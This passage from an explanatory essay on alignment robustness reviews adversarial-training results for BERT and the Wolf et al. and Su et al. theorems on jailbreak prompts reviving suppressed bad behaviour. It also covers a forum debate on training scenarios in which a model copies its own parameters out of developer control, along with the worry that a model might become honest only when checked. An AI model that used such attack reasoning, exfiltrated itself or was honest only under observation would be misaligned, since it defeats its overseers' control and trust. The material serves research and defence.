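Careful paraphrasing avoids part of the problem, because a person or model checks the meaning of each prompt instead of relying on a distance measure. But a model trained on faithful paraphrases may still learn to ignore changes that the paraphrases didn't make. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested this in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, using models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, a sentence about employers who are still driving implies that employers continue to operate motor vehicles. When an edit replaced "employers" with "employee" in the second sentence, the model still judged that it followed.

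The table shows the results for BERT. A synonym failure means swapping in synonyms changes the model's answer, and an antonym failure means swapping in an antonym doesn't change it.

| Training | Accuracy | Synonym failures | Antonym failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Random synonym swaps | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Synonym swaps chosen to fool the model | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
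| Synonyms and antonyms | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Training on random synonym swaps reduced synonym failures by 26 points but raised antonym failures by 6. With another model, RoBERTa, antonym failures rose by 11 points. This supports the earlier worry that training only on rephrasings teaches a model to ignore wording that matters. But swaps chosen to fool BERT cut synonym failures by 15 points and left antonym failures about the same, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

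The last row shows the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, which pulls the hidden states of sentences with synonyms together and pushes those with antonyms apart. Antonym failures fell a lot, but synonym failures fell less than with either kind of synonym training. The method's training also used the same kind of antonym swap as the test. Joshi and He found that a model that learns from one kind of edit may get worse at detecting others.

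Both failure rates are approximate, because swapping in an antonym doesn't always change the right answer and swapping in a synonym sometimes does. For example, replacing "race" with "competition" in "the whole race of human kind" changes the meaning.

### Behaviour that training reduces but does not remove

Hostile users can choose any prompt, so rare failures matter more. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions, some prompt can bring back a behaviour that training has made rare but not removed.

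They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved ($P_-$) and one well behaved ($P_+$):

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. After a prompt $s$, the odds that the model continues like the bad source are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

A prompt that the bad source would be much more likely to produce therefore raises the odds. Suppose each sentence of such a prompt multiplies them by $e^{\beta}$. The odds become about even after

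$$n\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

sentences, and a few more make bad behaviour nearly certain. With $\beta=5$, a share of one in a million takes about 3 sentences to overcome and a share of one in a trillion takes about 6. Making the bad source a million times rarer only doubles the length of the prompt.

A small chance of bad behaviour is not enough for the theorem to apply. The bad source must also keep behaving badly after every prompt and stay distinguishable from the good one however long the prompt becomes. Training on hostile prompts might break these conditions. If a model learns to refuse after the kind of text that the bad source would produce, the simple mixture may no longer describe it. The theorem also covers only a model with fixed parameters, not a system with a separate filter or a limit on prompt length.

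Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They couldn't extract its bad source, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and prompted the original model with text from the copy. The original began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, close to what their formula predicted. A well-behaved opening prompt delayed this by about one sentence. This shows that the mechanism can work in a real model. However, disagreeable remarks are much easier to bring back than detailed dangerous instructions, and the model is now old.

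They also estimated that $\beta$ was about five times larger in the chat model than in the version without chat training. They therefore conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger with the right prompt.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They split each prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query that asks for it. An attacker can change only the query. They assume that harmful answers remain possible after safety training, and that an attacker can shift the model's output probabilities by a limited amount. From this they prove a lower bound on the probability that some query produces a harmful answer. The bound is higher when the attacker can shift the probabilities further, and when there are more harmful answers relative to safe ones. Because they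 assume that harmful answers remain possible, their proof can't show that training is unable to remove them.

Su and colleagues also propose a change to training that can make attacks fail more often, even if some attack always exists. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original answers, but those answers may be harmful when the prompt is harmful. Su and colleagues instead penalise the model for moving too far from the answers it originally gave when a safety instruction was added to the prompt. This lowered average attack success from 42% to 37% on one set of harmful requests and from 28% to 21% on another, while conversation quality fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6 out of 10.

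*Emergence World* (2026), a paper about groups of AI agents that run for long periods, concludes from Wolf and colleagues' theorem and other limits on filtering that safety training makes attacks harder but can't guarantee safety by itself. This reading is reasonable because the theorem shows that a successful attack prompt exists, but not how long an attacker would need to find it. Ziegler and colleagues measured that time and found that adversarial training roughly doubled it.

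### The debate over broader training sets

If a model can't learn from a feature that never varies, an obvious response is to vary more features. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a January 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued for doing this before AI systems become powerful enough to take over.

The author, who had worked in a laboratory that trained networks to recognise objects, uses forks as an analogy. A network that has seen forks with three to five tines may fail on one with two or six, even if the material, angle and lighting are familiar. A network may also have seen forks with three and five tines but never four. The author wants developers to work out where such gaps are and fill them.

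The post recommends training examples that vary both the decisions the model faces and the details that shouldn't affect them, such as the setting and the length of the prompt. In one such decision, a user argues convincingly that the model should copy its own parameters out of the developer's control. In another, the model realises that it could influence people to run the world better. The author expects that including a small share of these examples would have little downside, and would be safer than hoping that good behaviour on small tasks extends to very important ones.

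The author also thinks this could backfire. If most of a model's training rewards seeking power and a little of it teaches the model to call itself a helpful assistant, a model that reasons well might conclude that the description is false.

One commenter asked why developers shouldn't directly use the process that produces the good decisions, instead of training another model on its output. The author replied that training is more efficient, and that a capable model might more easily ignore a written instruction than a habit learned in training. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic seemed to have tried the proposal with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that this increased evaluation awareness. The author called this bad news and suggested that a wider range of contexts might make the examples look less like tests, but wasn't sure how much this would help.

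A third objection was more basic. The commenter had asked researchers for years how to describe the range of text a model learned from, and found no good answer. Without one, a developer can't tell which dimensions are relevant or how to broaden them. The commenter also thought the space of possible prompts is so large that covering even slightly more of it would either leave far too few examples of each kind of prompt or require vastly more data.

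The author agreed that nobody knows how to describe this space, but suggested that its relevant dimensions include abstract ones, such as honesty and following instructions, which models already seem to represent. Even then, training might strengthen the wrong dimension. For example, a model rewarded for honesty could learn to be honest only when someone can check its answers.

The worry about data is probably too pessimistic, because a model that can learn about each feature separately doesn't need examples of most combinations, as the counting example shows. Unknown dimensions are a harder problem, because a developer can't deliberately vary a feature that nobody has thought of, and a test that leaves out the same feature won't reveal the gap.

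Anthropic's later experiments give some support to both sides. Training on varied conversations about users' dilemmas improved behaviour more broadly than training on scenarios close to the tests. But the answers in the two datasets also differed, so the experiments don't show which dimensions of the prompts mattered.
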